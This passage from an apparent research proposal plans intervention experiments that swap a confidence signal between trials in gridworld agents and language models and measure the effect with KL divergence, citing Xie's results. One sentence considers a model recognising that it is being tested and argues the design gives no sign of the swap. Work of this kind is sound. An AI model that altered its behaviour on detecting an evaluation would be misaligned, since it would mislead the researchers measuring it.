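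The main intervention would replace the confidence signal on an easy trial with the one from a hard trial, leaving the cue unchanged. Different numbers carry this signal in different networks, so researchers have to find them again at every stage, but they can always define the replacement in the same way. They should also swap signals between two trials with equal confidence, to check whether any disturbance makes the agent look again. Experiments that planted thoughts in language models have shown that the models can react to a disturbance without identifying its content. Recognising the test would not help a model, because the text contains no sign of the swap.

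The effect needs a measure that works for both gridworld agents and language models. In *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, Xie used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of each possible action before and after an intervention:

*D* = Σ *P*(action) × ln(*P*(action) / *P*′(action))

Here *P* is the probability before the intervention and *P*′ the probability after it. If the odds between two actions change from 50:50 to 60:40, the value is 0.02. When Xie shifted the confidence of the add-on agents, the average was below 0.00001, equivalent to moving a 50:50 choice by about 0.2 percentage points at most. Xie used only one size of shift and suggests trying several. A larger shift in a genuine confidence signal should have a larger effect, at least until the agent looks again on every trial.

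The later stages will probably have too few training runs to show how often training produces the mechanism. Outsiders would have to use open models or work with a developer to carry out the swap.

Even if researchers found the mechanism at stage 5, they might not know how much the model relies on it, as the history of induction heads suggests. They would have to disable the confidence signal during ordinary questions and measure whether the model makes more errors or runs more unnecessary searches. If neither number changed, the mechanism would have carried over from the gridworld but would have little effect in the larger system.
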